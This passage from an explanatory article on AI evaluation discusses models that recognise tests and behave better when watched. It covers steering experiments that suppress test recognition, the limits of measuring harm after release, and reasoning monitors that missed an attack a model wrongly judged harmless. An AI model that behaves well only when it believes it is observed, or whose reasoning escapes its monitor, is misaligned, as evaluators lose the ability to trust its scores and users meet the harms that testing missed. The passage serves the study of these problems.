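Replays reveal little about very rare harms or new abilities. If a failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a replay of a million conversations has less than a 10% chance of containing it. Old conversations also won't show what users will ask once a model can do something new.

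### Suppressing the sense of being tested

Researchers with access to a model's internal activity can try to stop the model from recognising tests, as Anthropic did with Claude Sonnet 4.5. If the model then misbehaves more, the obvious conclusion is that it had behaved well only because it recognised the test.

Feng and colleagues' experiment shows that suppression can also weaken the model's tendency to refuse harmful requests, which makes the model look worse than it would be in real use. When they suppressed the same neurons but preserved their contribution to refusal, about half of the lost refusals came back, while mentions of tests stayed rare. Anthropic's check with random patterns couldn't rule out this effect for Sonnet 4.5, because the patterns linked to testing might also be connected to refusal.

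If suppressing test recognition doesn't change a model's behaviour, that result is also hard to interpret, because the suppression may have missed the part of recognition that matters. When Zhuang and Aranguri steered Qwen3-32B away from recognising tests, its remaining mentions of being tested became vaguer. The share of mentions that referred to safety tests, the kind most closely linked to refusal, fell only from 44% to 38%.

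Suppression is therefore best used as a warning. If misbehaviour rises sharply, the tester has reason to doubt a good score and look further. The new rate isn't a valid upper bound on harm in deployment, since nobody knows whether the altered model behaves as the original would there.

### Measuring after release

Measuring harm in real conversations avoids the recognition problem, as the road tests did for cars. The model in the example would give about 15 harmful answers in its first 299 real conversations, so even a very small initial release would almost certainly show that it is harmful. The developer can then widen the release as evidence accumulates, much as in the staged rewards for drug companies.

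The estimated rate of harm depends on how much of the harm the monitor catches. If a monitor that catches every harmful conversation finds none in a million chosen at random, the 95% upper bound on the rate of harmful conversations is about 3 per million. If the monitor catches only half of them, the bound doubles to about 6 per million. The tester has to estimate the monitor's catch rate separately, for example by having people check a sample of the conversations it passed.

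That rate may be low for the failures seen in July. Many monitors read a model's written reasoning, and a model that wrongly concludes its targets are simulated will describe an attack as harmless. Järviniemi and colleagues report that, for this reason, Anthropic's own monitor would probably not have flagged the model's behaviour in a similar incident there.

Measurement after release also detects harm only after it has happened. Showing that a failure occurs less than once in 10 million conversations takes about 30 million conversations without one. A popular chatbot could reach that number quickly, but if the true rate were one in 10 million, about three people would have experienced the failure by then.
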